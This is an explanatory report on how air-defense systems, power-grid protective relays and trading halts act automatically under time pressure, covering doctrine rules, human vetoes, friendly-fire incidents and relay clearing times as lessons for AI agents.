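# Lessons for AI agents from automatic air defense, grid protection and trading halts

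## Why these systems act before a person can decide

Warships, missile batteries, power grids and stock exchanges all have automatic systems that can take drastic action without a person's approval. A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile, a switch disconnects a high-voltage line from the grid, or an exchange's computers stop all trading in a share. These industries are largely unrelated and adopted such systems at different times, but they all did so mainly because a person could not understand the situation and approve a response in time. Utilities have used these systems for about a century, navies and armies since the 1980s, and stock exchanges since the years after the crash of October 1987. Their experience is now relevant to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks through software or machines, often without a person approving each step.

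### The systems

Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, first went to sea in 1983. It links a radar, computers and the ship's missile launchers into one chain that runs "from detection to kill" (U.S. Navy, *AEGIS Weapon System*). The radar steers its beam electronically, so it can search, guide missiles and follow more than 100 targets at the same time. The whole sequence, from detecting an object to guiding a missile toward it, can take seconds. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes the steps. After the radar detects an object, the computers merge reports from several sensors into a single track, a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. Operators select a weapon, the computers work out when to launch and where the missile will meet its target, and the missile flies out under radar guidance.

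Phalanx is a ship's last defense if its missiles fail to stop an attack. It is a 20-millimeter rotary gun with its own radar. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, it automatically searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The carrier USS Coral Sea received the first one in 1980. Against missiles and aircraft, Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about twenty seconds.

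Patriot does on land roughly what Aegis does at sea. A battery has six parts, according to the Congressional Research Service: generators, a radar, a control station, launchers, an antenna mast and the interceptor missiles. The US Army fielded Patriot in 1984 to defend against aircraft. According to *Patriot*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, later versions can also engage ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and loitering munitions, and 18 countries operate the system.

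On a power grid, a protective relay measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker, a heavy electrical switch, to open when it detects a fault. The usual fault is a short circuit, for instance when a sagging line touches a tree, which makes voltage drop and current surge. *Recent Blackouts in US and Continental Europe* (Bialek, 2004) explains for non-engineers how a common type of relay uses these changes to locate the fault. The relay divides voltage by current. This ratio is tiny at the short circuit, where voltage is close to zero and current is very high, and it grows with distance, so it gives a rough distance to the fault. If the fault is on the relay's own line, the breaker opens and takes that line out of service, and the control room finds out afterwards.

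A trading halt is an automatic pause in trading when a price or index moves past a set limit. It can cover one share or the whole market. The exchange's computers continuously compare prices with the limit. When a price crosses it, they stop matching buyers with sellers, typically for several minutes, without anyone at the exchange having to judge whether the move was justified.

### The response deadline

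All these systems exist because time is short. The response deadline is the time between the first usable sign of a threat and the last moment at which acting still helps. Within that time, the system has to turn the first faint sensor signal into a reliable detection, a decision has to be made, and the action has to be carried out. If all three steps fit when a person makes the decision, the system can wait for approval. If they don't, the designers can look for an earlier warning or a faster response. If neither frees enough time, they have to remove the person from the decision.

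A grid can face a deadline that people can meet and one that they can't within the same few minutes. At 12:30 on 23 September 2003, a nuclear power station in southern Sweden shut down, and the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts. Bialek writes that the reliability rules gave operators about 15 minutes to rearrange the network and start up other plants so that the system could again survive the loss of any one component. Five minutes later, a damaged switch in a substation on the opposite coast collapsed, and an electric arc connected two busbars, the heavy conductors where several lines meet. Relays directly detected the short circuit and tripped the breakers on every line into both busbars before any operator could have acted.

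### A missile over the horizon

The naval case allows an actual calculation, because what limits a ship's warning is mostly the curve of the Earth. An anti-ship missile that flies a few meters above the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is quite close. The distance in kilometers at which a radar can first detect it is approximately

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in meters. Each square root gives the distance from one of the two to the horizon between them. The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, enlarged by a third because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward.

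A radar 16 meters above the water can first detect a missile flying at 4 meters when it is about 25 kilometers away (4.12 × (√16 + √4)). A missile traveling at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 82 seconds. At 900 meters per second, it takes 27 seconds.

The crew doesn't have all of those 82 or 27 seconds, because the interceptor needs time to fly out. Suppose it averages 900 meters per second, a round figure for illustration. If the ship launches t seconds after the missile appears, the two meet at a distance from the ship of

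r = u (d − vt) / (u + v)

with u the interceptor's speed and v the missile's.

| Missile speed | Horizon to ship | Meeting point, launch at once | Launch after 10 s | Launch after 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 82 s | 18.5 km | 16.3 km | 14.0 km |
| 900 m/s | 27 s | 12.4 km | 7.9 km | 3.4 km |

The slow missile travels 225 meters for each second the crew spends deciding. The crew can take twenty seconds and still have time for a second shot if the first one misses. The fast missile travels 450 meters per second, and a crew that takes twenty seconds gets its one interception less than four seconds before impact. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the time the radar needs to establish a track and assume that it detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon.

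In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired into the Red Sea, and the missile came within a mile of the ship. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* cites officials who told CNN that American destroyers had shot down earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At 300 meters per second, a missile covers eight miles in 43 seconds and one mile in about five. The incident shows how little time the last layer of defense has to act, but it isn't evidence that a person was too slow, because nobody explained publicly how the missile got through the outer defenses.

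On a power grid, high-voltage equipment generally has to clear a nearby short circuit within a few cycles of the alternating current, and one cycle lasts a fiftieth or a sixtieth of a second. If the fault lasts much longer, generators start to fall out of step with each other. Even a person waiting for a light to come on needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when it does, so a grid operator would be too slow even if no judgment were required. The fastest electronic trading leaves even less time, since computers respond to price changes in millionths of a second.

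### Physics, volume and competition

These deadlines don't all come from the same place, and the differences matter for what anyone could do about them.

Physics sets the deadline for responding to a missile or a short circuit. No rule or agreement on the defender's side can slow a missile already in flight, but the defender can sometimes detect it earlier. Raising the radar from 16 to 64 meters extends the horizon only from 25 to 41 kilometers, but a radar in an aircraft at 7,000 meters could detect the same missile from roughly 350 kilometers away. That would increase the warning time from 27 seconds to six and a half minutes, which gives a person time to think. A short circuit usually can't be detected early, because nothing measurable happens beforehand.

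The number of targets can also leave a crew short of time, even when it could judge any one of them. A crew that needs ten seconds to judge a track gets through eight in 82 seconds, so if twenty slow missiles arrive together, it never looks at the other twelve. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces the automation of American air defense to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm the operators. The pressure on a crew depends on how quickly targets arrive. The destroyer USS Carney shot down at least 38 drones and missiles in the Red Sea, but this took more than three months, and that total alone wouldn't put a crew under this kind of pressure.

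When there are too many decisions to make in the time available, adding people can help up to a point. That point comes early in an example from Work, in which an air-dropped dispenser releases 40 small munitions that each pick out and attack an armored vehicle within seconds. Having a person approve each attack would take 40 operators.

The US military's rules on autonomous weapons recognize both pressures, too little time to decide and too many attacks at once. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts certain weapons that work under an operator's supervision, including those that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

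Neither reason applies to trading. Nothing about a company's value requires anyone to respond to news within a millionth of a second. A trading firm has to be that fast because its rivals are, and a slower firm loses the good price to a rival or is left with an offer at an outdated price. Firms chose to compete this way when they put their computers next to the exchange's and paid for the fastest links between cities, and each improvement forced the others to match it. Of the three sources of time pressure, competition is the only one that goes away when everyone slows down. Since all that matters is who comes first, a rule that delayed every order equally would give everyone more time and leave the firms' ranking roughly the same.

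Missiles, like trading, are fast because of competition. Their designers have spent decades trying to outrun defenses. Governments could in principle agree to stop, but they would have to do so years before an attack, and a crew with a missile already on its radar can do nothing about its speed. An exchange, by contrast, can change the rules for the traders who compete on it every day.

The time available for a decision also depends on the threat rather than the machine. A U.S. Navy fact sheet from 2004 describes a Phalanx gun that engages missiles and aircraft automatically but keeps a person in the loop for small boats, helicopters and small, slow aircraft. The designers gave the same gun more or less authority depending on how much time each threat allows.

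In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot air defense system as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nearly full automation was reasonable there because there was no time, there was little else to hit by mistake, and the alternative was a nuclear explosion. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where the risk of misidentifying something is considerably greater, so early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which come in too fast for a person to take part directly in each step of the engagement. Hawley thinks the Army drew too much confidence from that war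 and came to rely on the automatic mode without preparing its crews to supervise it. The mode was justified for ballistic missiles because they leave so little time, but aircraft usually leave more.

### Approval, automatic action and the veto

The terms for Patriot's two modes also apply to all the other systems. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it. In automatic mode, the system acts unless a person stops it. A veto is the person's power to stop an automatic action before or while it happens.

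The two modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a broken headset. A semi-automatic system then holds fire, while an automatic one launches the missile. On a calm day this difference can be hard to see, because the same operator watches the same screen in both modes and may well agree with everything the computer proposes. The choice of mode should depend on whether it is worse to hold fire when the threat is real or to fire when it isn't.

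According to Hawley, a Patriot operator can veto an engagement by halting it before launch or aborting the missile in flight. Either way, the operator has to notice what the system is about to do, find a reason to doubt it and reach the control before the interceptor arrives. Timing is also part of the definition of an operator-supervised weapon in the glossary of the Department of Defense's directive. Such a weapon lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the window is too short for anyone to form a doubt, the weapon is in practice fully automatic, even though operators formally have a veto. With a grid relay, an engineer can switch it off beforehand or close the breaker again later, but nobody can intervene between the fault and the opening of the breaker.

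*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group argues that an operator with less than a few seconds to take in the situation becomes a rubber stamp. Against the fast missile in the table, a five-second delay would move the interception more than two kilometers closer to the ship. The proposal avoids this by excluding time-critical defensive systems and letting commanders waive the minimum.

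Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that policy should define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do once the weapon is active. Work similarly calls a blanket requirement for real-time supervision "neither realistic nor desirable", on the grounds that the important human decision is the one that starts the sequence. In air defense, neither camp would insist that a person approve each shot at a missile 27 seconds away. They disagree about weapons that have no such deadline. There, whoever wants to remove the pause for a human decision should have to justify it, because lack of time doesn't force its removal. The American rules may change anyway. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version of the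 directive within 90 days.

### Firing, disconnecting and pausing

These systems all act quickly, but their actions differ considerably, and so do the consequences of a mistake.

Operators may be able to abort an interceptor in flight, but they can't undo a hit, and if the target was a friendly aircraft, its crew is probably dead. Holding fire against a real missile can also kill people on the ship. Because either choice can be fatal, the argument over modes is much more bitter for weapons than for the other systems in this report.

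A relay that disconnects a line by mistake may do little direct harm, because the breaker can close again, sometimes within a second. But the line's load moves at once to neighboring lines, and if that overloads them, their relays disconnect them too. In Bialek's timeline of the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, lines failed in Ohio for about an hour, slowly enough for people to have intervened. A full cascade then began at 16:10:36, and by 16:10:45 it had split the northeast from the rest of the eastern grid. Although each disconnection was reversible, undoing the combined effect of those nine seconds took days.

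A trading halt doesn't directly destroy anything or move load onto anyone. Shareholders keep their shares, though they may lose money because they can't sell during the pause, and some may rush to sell elsewhere. The halt also gives people time to make the next decision, which an interceptor missile or a relay can't do. When prices have been moving too fast for people to follow, traders can use the pause to read the news, check their own software for faults and cancel orders. This works because a market can stop for a few minutes, while a grid has to match supply to demand at every instant and an incoming missile keeps moving.

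## How air defense crews set limits on automatic firing

A crew that has no time to approve each shot can decide beforehand which shots to allow. Hours or days before an attack, a ship's captain can authorize the combat system to fire on any unidentified object that approaches fast and low from a given direction. The decision covers a class of objects, an area and a period of time instead of one target. The captain can decide calmly, but has to do so without seeing the actual object on the screen, and has to predict what else might fit the description.

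On Aegis ships, crews give this advance authority through doctrine statements, which are rules they enter in the combat system before action. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan described them in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an interview series of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), as parameters that the crew sets ahead of time and the system then follows. Druggan ran the Aegis missile defense program and had earlier commanded a destroyer. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, likewise describes crews inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats".

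### From track to response

The sequence starts with a track, but the object's position on the screen is already slightly out of date because the radar pulse takes time to travel out and back and the computers take time to process the echo. The computers can easily predict how far an airliner in level flight has moved in the meantime, but they cannot easily do so for a fast missile that maneuvers. Druggan lists further errors in the ship's own position, the radar beam and the interceptor's flight, which engineers add up in an "error budget". The speed and range that the system checks against its limits are therefore estimates.

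The track also needs an identity, such as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. The most direct evidence comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange in which the ship sends a challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns the right answer. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence proves very little, since an enemy missile, a light aircraft without a transponder and a friendly jet with a broken one all fail to answer. When there is no answer, operators have to go by how the track behaves. Druggan gives the example of two aircraft flying close together far from any airport, which are probably not commercial. An aircraft that turns hard is probably not commercial either. Aegis has separate doctrine for identification that automates some of this sorting, so an identification mistake can carry over into the decision to fire.

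The computers then compare the track with the active doctrine statements. Each statement pairs a response with limits on speed, height, bearing (the compass direction from the ship), range and identity. If the track falls outside any limit, that statement produces no response, although another statement may cover the track and the crew can still engage it by hand. If the track is within all the limits, the system goes as far toward firing as its mode allows. Druggan and his interviewer name four modes.

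| Mode | What the system does | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Every step of the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Suggests an engagement | The decision to act on the suggestion |
| Auto | Works through the engagement up to the last button, and in some cases presses it | The last button, or a veto |
| Auto-Special | Fires when a track matches | A veto |

Auto mode is semi-automatic if the crew has reserved the final button press for itself. Auto-Special is fully automatic, and Druggan says that crews use it only in certain situations. In both modes, the sailors on watch also control a switch with a firing and a nonfiring position. The ship can't launch missiles while the switch is at nonfiring, even if the doctrine statements allow a launch.

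Crews choose these limits. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, told The War Zone in *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that Aegis could in theory have operated fully autonomously from the first day, and that crews decide how far to trust it. He expects them to rely on the automation more and more because engagements happen too fast for anything except "command by negation", meaning a veto. Lockheed Martin has a commercial interest in that view, but it is hard to dispute for a missile that arrives 27 seconds after it clears the horizon. It is much weaker for aircraft. Crews that have automatic modes also may not use them. People, not an automatic mode, made the decision when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

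### One rule and three tracks

The Navy doesn't publish its doctrine statements, so this example is invented. Suppose a destroyer's captain expects an attack from a hostile coast to the east. The captain approves a statement for Auto-Special that covers anything fast, low and close in that direction, unless the system has identified it as friendly or neutral. Three tracks then appear.

| | Doctrine statement | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet, IFF broken |
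|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | above 250 m/s | 290 m/s | 230 m/s (fails) | 280 m/s |
| Height | below 100 m | 5 m | 10,000 m (fails) | 60 m |
| Bearing | 030° to 120° | 070° | 085° | 100° |
| Range | under 30 km | 24 km | 28 km | just under 30 km |
| Identity | unknown or hostile | unknown | neutral (fails) | unknown |
| Result | | ship fires | no response | ship fires |

The missile meets every condition, so the ship fires as soon as the radar has a firm track. The airliner fails on speed, height and identity. Failing any one condition prevents automatic firing, so the airliner would be safe under this rule even if its transponder stopped working.

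A friendly jet is returning from a strike, flying low and fast to avoid enemy radar, and its transponder is damaged. The pilot has done nothing wrong and the combat system is working as designed, but the jet meets all five conditions for automatic firing, so the ship fires at it.

The crew has time to prevent this. With the radar 16 meters above the water, a jet flying at 60 meters comes over the horizon about 48 kilometers away and takes 65 seconds to reach the 30-kilometer limit. In that time, an operator can call the pilot, check the schedule of returning flights and change the track's identity to friendly, so that the rule no longer applies to it. After launch, an interceptor that averages 900 meters per second needs another 25 seconds to reach the jet, and the crew may still be able to abort it. But someone has to be working on this track, which on a busy day may be one of a dozen unidentified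 tracks.

The captain can also narrow the rule, but every way of doing so costs some protection:

- Lowering the ceiling from 100 to 30 meters would exclude the jet. It would also exclude any missile that approaches at a height between 30 and 100 meters.
- Requiring a hostile identity would exclude the jet too, but then someone has to establish that a real missile is hostile in the first seconds after it appears.
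- Leaving out the bearings from 095° to 105° would create a safe corridor for returning aircraft, and a gap in the automatic defense for any missile that comes down the same corridor.
- Cutting the range limit to 15 kilometers would give the crew another 54 seconds to identify the jet. The interceptor would then meet the missile about 11 kilometers from the ship instead of 18, which leaves less room for a second shot.

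A doctrine statement depends on a prediction that nothing friendly will fly in the way it describes, in the area it covers, while it is active. If the ship sails closer to its own carrier, or the carrier's jets start using a different route home, that prediction can become wrong even though nobody has changed the statement.

### Phalanx and its narrower criteria

The US Navy looked for a last-ditch gun after missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. According to Naval Gazing's *Phalanx* (2021), the Navy needed the weapon, called Phalanx, so urgently that it used an existing rotary cannon. Phalanx combines every step from search to cease-fire in a single mounting, while other naval guns split these steps among separate systems, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. Early versions were not connected to a ship self-defense system, so even if the ship's computers had correctly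 identified a track as friendly, the gun did not receive that information. It also has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system of its own.

Phalanx selects its targets by how they move. The object must be getting closer, it must be able to reach the ship from its present course, and its speed must be between a set minimum and maximum. The Navy does not publish the exact values. Even the gun's range is listed as classified in a Navy fact sheet that the Department of Defense has republished.

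NavWeaps reports that the version of the gun introduced in 1988, when in automatic control, ranks the first six threats at about 9.1 kilometers and engages at about 3.7 kilometers. A missile crosses the 5.4 kilometers between those points in 18 seconds at 300 meters per second, or in six seconds at 900 meters per second. An operator has roughly that long to intervene between ranking and firing.

The Phalanx operator's panel has a hold-fire control, which stops the gun from firing while its radars keep searching and tracking. The crew can also leave the gun in manual mode, in which a person must give the final command. Either restriction can be dangerous if a real missile arrives. The captain of the frigate USS Stark told reporters in 1987 that his crew was still switching the gun from manual to automatic during an attack that killed 37 sailors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time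 to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

The captain's advance decision is much cruder for Phalanx than for Aegis. The captain mostly decides whether the gun is free to fire at all, instead of describing in detail what the ship may fire on. That is reasonable on the open sea in wartime, where an object four kilometers away heading for the ship at missile speed is almost certainly a missile. It is less reasonable close to other ships or during an exercise, and accidents happened in both settings.

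### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate Jarrett nearby. Missouri launched chaff, radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit Missouri.

The accounts differ on when this happened. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places that attack shortly before five in the morning and the burst in the afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In that account, another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, reported a probable missile after its crew saw smoke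 ashore, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri launched chaff in response to the false alarm, and the chaff fell between the two American ships.

The War Zone's version is more convincing because it separates the two alarms in a video filmed aboard Missouri. It also explains that Jarrett's gun didn't fire in the morning because the missile was out of range. Cox was an intelligence officer on the regional naval staff during the war, and his recollection of the morning attack in *H-059-1* doesn't mention any gunfire from Jarrett. That is only weak support, since he doesn't mention the afternoon alarm either.

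Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. All but one bounced off, and the other went through thin metal into a guest berth without hurting anyone. The Department of Defense says the ships were two to three miles apart. That is far beyond the gun's effective range of 1.5 kilometers but mostly within its maximum range, which NavWeaps lists as 5.5 kilometers. This fits the official explanation that the rounds had lost most of their energy.

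The public record doesn't settle whether the gun fired outside its rules. The official account states that it "malfunctioned", but introduces this with "For some reason" and doesn't identify a fault. A chaff cloud drifting on the wind should be too slow to pass the speed test, which suggests that something did go wrong in the radar or the computer. But the chaff had just flown from Missouri toward Jarrett, so for a moment it may have been approaching fairly fast, and a working gun might have accepted it as a target.

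Repairing any fault would have solved only part of the problem. The gun's firing criteria covered the target but not what was behind it, so a burst at a real missile in the same place could also have hit Missouri. The crew could have blocked automatic fire toward the battleship, but would then have had no automatic protection on that side.

### Yūgiri and the A-6, 1996

On 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise far west of Hawaii, an American A-6E attack jet towed a target so that the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri could practice with its Phalanx guns. The destroyer shot down the jet. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yūgiri picked them up within minutes.

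The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes a simple plan in which the crew would identify the jet as it approached, then find the target behind it and fire. The sky was clear, and the jet flew at 700 feet and 340 knots (about 175 meters per second). The gun fired 50 rounds a second.

The day after the accident, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) cited a Japanese navy official who thought a mechanical problem might have been responsible. The Japanese investigation instead concluded in October that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake, according to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

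On this evidence, Phalanx operated according to its rules. The officer released it while a low aircraft was approaching, and none of its criteria could distinguish a jet towing a target from an attacker. The aviators were supposed to be protected by a procedure that required people to wait until the jet was clear before releasing the gun, but the designers hadn't built an equivalent into the gun itself.

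The two navies disagreed about how much time the procedure allowed. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, a distance the jet would cover in 23 seconds. A Japanese official said the cable was 100 meters long, which the jet would cover in little more than half a second. If the American figure is right, the officer had a reasonable interval and fired too early. But if the cable was only 100 meters long, the exercise left almost no room for error, and much of the blame belongs to its design rather than to the two officers.

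Later versions of Phalanx have an infrared camera aligned with the gun, which The War Zone describes as a visual way to tell friend from foe. An operator could have used it to recognize an A-6 in clear weather, but an operator facing a fast missile hardly has time to look.

### Who may write, activate and cancel the rules

The Japanese investigators held two officers responsible even though a machine had aimed the gun. The US Navy follows a similar principle. Druggan says that the captain of an Aegis ship is accountable for every weapon that leaves it, including those fired under doctrine, because "we can't blame the algorithm for a mishap". The captain must therefore approve the doctrine statements. Specialists in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, enter them in the system. The tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf,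 normally activates them within the captain's limits.

Far more people should be able to stop a launch than to authorize one, because a crew can't undo a hit but can still fire after an unnecessary stop if there is time. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes an investigation into the December 2024 shootdown of a US Navy jet, which found that the officer supervising the watch failed for almost five minutes to "negate" or "break engage" an engagement, or to order "hold fire" or "cease fire". The first two orders cancel a particular engagement. In US air defense usage, cease fire forbids new shots but lets missiles already in flight continue, so it comes too late for a pilot with an interceptor already on the way. Hold fire also forbids new shots, but requires the crew to destroy missiles in flight if it can.

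Aegis ships are laid out to help people catch each other's mistakes. Druggan traces this to Wayne Meyer, the admiral who led the creation of Aegis and warned against single points of failure among people as well as equipment. The captain, the tactical action officer and others can follow the battle on a large shared display. But if the system shows a friendly jet as unknown, everyone in the room sees the same error, and a second officer is unlikely to catch it without another source of information, such as a radio call to the pilot.

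### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons classifies them mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but the general class of targets described in a doctrine statement doesn't. Under these definitions, Aegis in Auto-Special and Phalanx in automatic mode are autonomous weapons, even though a captain has approved the rules and an operator can step in.

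Such weapons are exempt from the directive's senior review when they are used for local defense and four conditions hold:

- An operator supervises the weapon and can end an engagement.
- The weapon selects and engages equipment rather than people, though a crewed aircraft is equipment with people inside.
- Its purpose is to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It defends an installation with personnel, or a ship or vehicle with people on board.

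The directive doesn't define "time-critical" in seconds or "saturation" as a number of targets. A separate exemption covers the defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels that are already deployed. It also requires an operator's supervision and limits the targets to equipment, but it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. This is odd, because the case for firing without approval is weaker when nobody is on board.

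Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. Their designers must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and show them which actions the system will perform. If a weapon can't complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get input from an operator. Officials must record why they consider a weapon exempt, and commanders can't use it outside the exempt conditions without senior approval. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The directive also accounts for the drawbacks of holding fire, since its definition of minimizing failures rules out reducing the risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets".

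This text dates from January 2023 and was still in force when the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days. That month President Trump also told the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the existing definitions. The deadline fell in late summer, and it isn't publicly clear whether the department met it. By December the Pentagon was setting internal deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The most important question for ships' defenses is whether a new version keeps the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. Without it, a supervised defensive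 weapon could be exempt from senior review even where a person has plenty of time to decide.

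## How protective relays decide when to disconnect a line

Protective relays, like the combat systems of Aegis ships, act on rules that people set in advance. A captain can cancel a doctrine statement at any moment, but a relay's settings may stay in place for years. A relay's rules are also much simpler. A distance relay, a common type on long lines, estimates how far away a fault is, waits for a time that depends on the distance, then opens a circuit breaker.

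### Why a fault must end so quickly

The large generators on a grid turn in step with each other. Normally each turbine supplies as much power as its generator sends out, so the generator's speed stays constant. A short circuit right outside the power station drops the voltage to almost zero, so the generator can send out almost no power. The turbine keeps driving it, because even fast-closing steam valves act too late to help during the fault. The rotor therefore speeds up and moves ahead of the other generators. Engineers call this lead the rotor angle, δ.

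When the breakers disconnect the fault, the generator can send power again. Because its rotor is ahead, it sends out more than the turbine puts in, which slows it down. But beyond a certain angle, the generator again sends out less than it receives, speeds up further and falls out of step, and its own protection has to disconnect it. In *Transient stability analysis and improvement*, Van Cutsem (2019) defines the critical clearing time as the longest that a fault can last without making the generator fall out of step.

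Birchfield (2025), in *Energy Methods for Stability Analysis*, explains the calculation as a balance of energy. The rotor must be able to give up after the fault all the extra energy that it gained during it. In the simplest case, the generator can send no power at all during the fault, and its connection to a much larger grid returns to full strength afterwards. The symbols are:

- P, the turbine's power as a fraction of the generator's rating, and Pmax, the most power that the connection can carry, in the same units
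- δ0, the rotor angle before the fault, in radians, where sin δ0 = P/Pmax
- δc, the largest angle at which disconnecting the fault still saves the generator
- H, the energy stored in the rotating machine at normal speed divided by its rating, which gives a number of seconds
- ω, the normal electrical speed, 2π times the grid's frequency
- t, the critical clearing time, in seconds

During the fault, the rotor gains energy in proportion to P(δc − δ0). Afterwards, it can give up at most Pmax(cos δc + cos δ0) − P(π − δ0 − δc) before it passes the angle at which braking stops. Setting the two equal and dividing by Pmax gives

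cos δc = (π − 2δ0) sin δ0 − cos δ0

With no power going out, the rotor accelerates at a constant rate, ωP/2H. The time it takes to reach δc is therefore

t = √(4H(δc − δ0)/(ωP))

For a generator with H = 5 seconds and P = 0.8 on a 60-hertz grid, with a connection that can carry 1.8, the starting angle is 0.461 radians, or 26 degrees. The first formula gives cos δc = 0.091, so the critical angle is 1.480 radians, or 85 degrees. The second gives a time limit of √(20 × 1.019/(377 × 0.8)), or about 0.26 seconds, which is 15.6 cycles of the alternating current. At P = 1.0, the limit would be less than 0.20 seconds.

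The limit is sharp. NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, part of an Indian online engineering course, simulates a similar generator that briefly loses its connection. The generator stays in step if the interruption lasts 0.2530 seconds but falls out of step at 0.2531 seconds.

Relays and breakers are usually fast enough. *Cybersecurity for Distance Relay Protection* (McDermott, Doty and colleagues, 2020) puts the total time to clear a fault at around 5 cycles if it is on the nearer part of the line, and some equipment needs only 3. The relay takes very little of that time, because it has to distinguish a fault from a tolerable disturbance within a fraction of a cycle, according to *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2011). In the worked example, the rotor moves only 6 degrees in the first 5 cycles but 54 degrees in 15, because the angle grows with the square of the time.

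McDermott and colleagues give a clearing time of about 25 cycles for faults near the far end of a line. That would be too slow for a fault right next to the example generator, but a generator can still send out part of its power during a more distant fault. They simulated both clearing times on an artificial model of the Texas grid. The generator they followed barely survived the slower one, and its rotor swung by 27 degrees, compared with 12.5 for the faster one.

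Speed also matters for reasons besides stability. A line that keeps arcing against a tree is more likely to start a wildfire, and the fault current strains every transformer it passes through. McDermott and colleagues describe a power station where the forces from outside faults had gradually pushed two conductors in a large transformer toward each other. In 2005 the transformer failed, and the generator was idle for 17 days.

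### Estimating the distance to a fault

As Bialek explained, the relay divides voltage by current to get an impedance in ohms. Every kilometer of line adds roughly the same impedance, so if a line has 0.4 ohms per kilometer, a reading of 28 ohms means the fault is about 70 kilometers away.

The estimate is not exact, since the sensors have small errors and the arc adds some resistance of its own. A relay set to cover precisely its own line would sometimes trip for a fault just past the end of it. Engineers therefore divide its reach into zones:

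- Zone 1 covers 80 to 90 percent of the line, according to GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Distance Relays*, and the relay trips without any deliberate delay.
- Zone 2 covers the rest of the line and part of the next one. *Application of Settings*, a chapter of a relay manual, gives a typical reach of 125 percent of the line and a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.
- Zone 3 reaches across the next line, and McDermott and colleagues give a total clearing time of 60 to 90 cycles, or 1 to 1.5 seconds.

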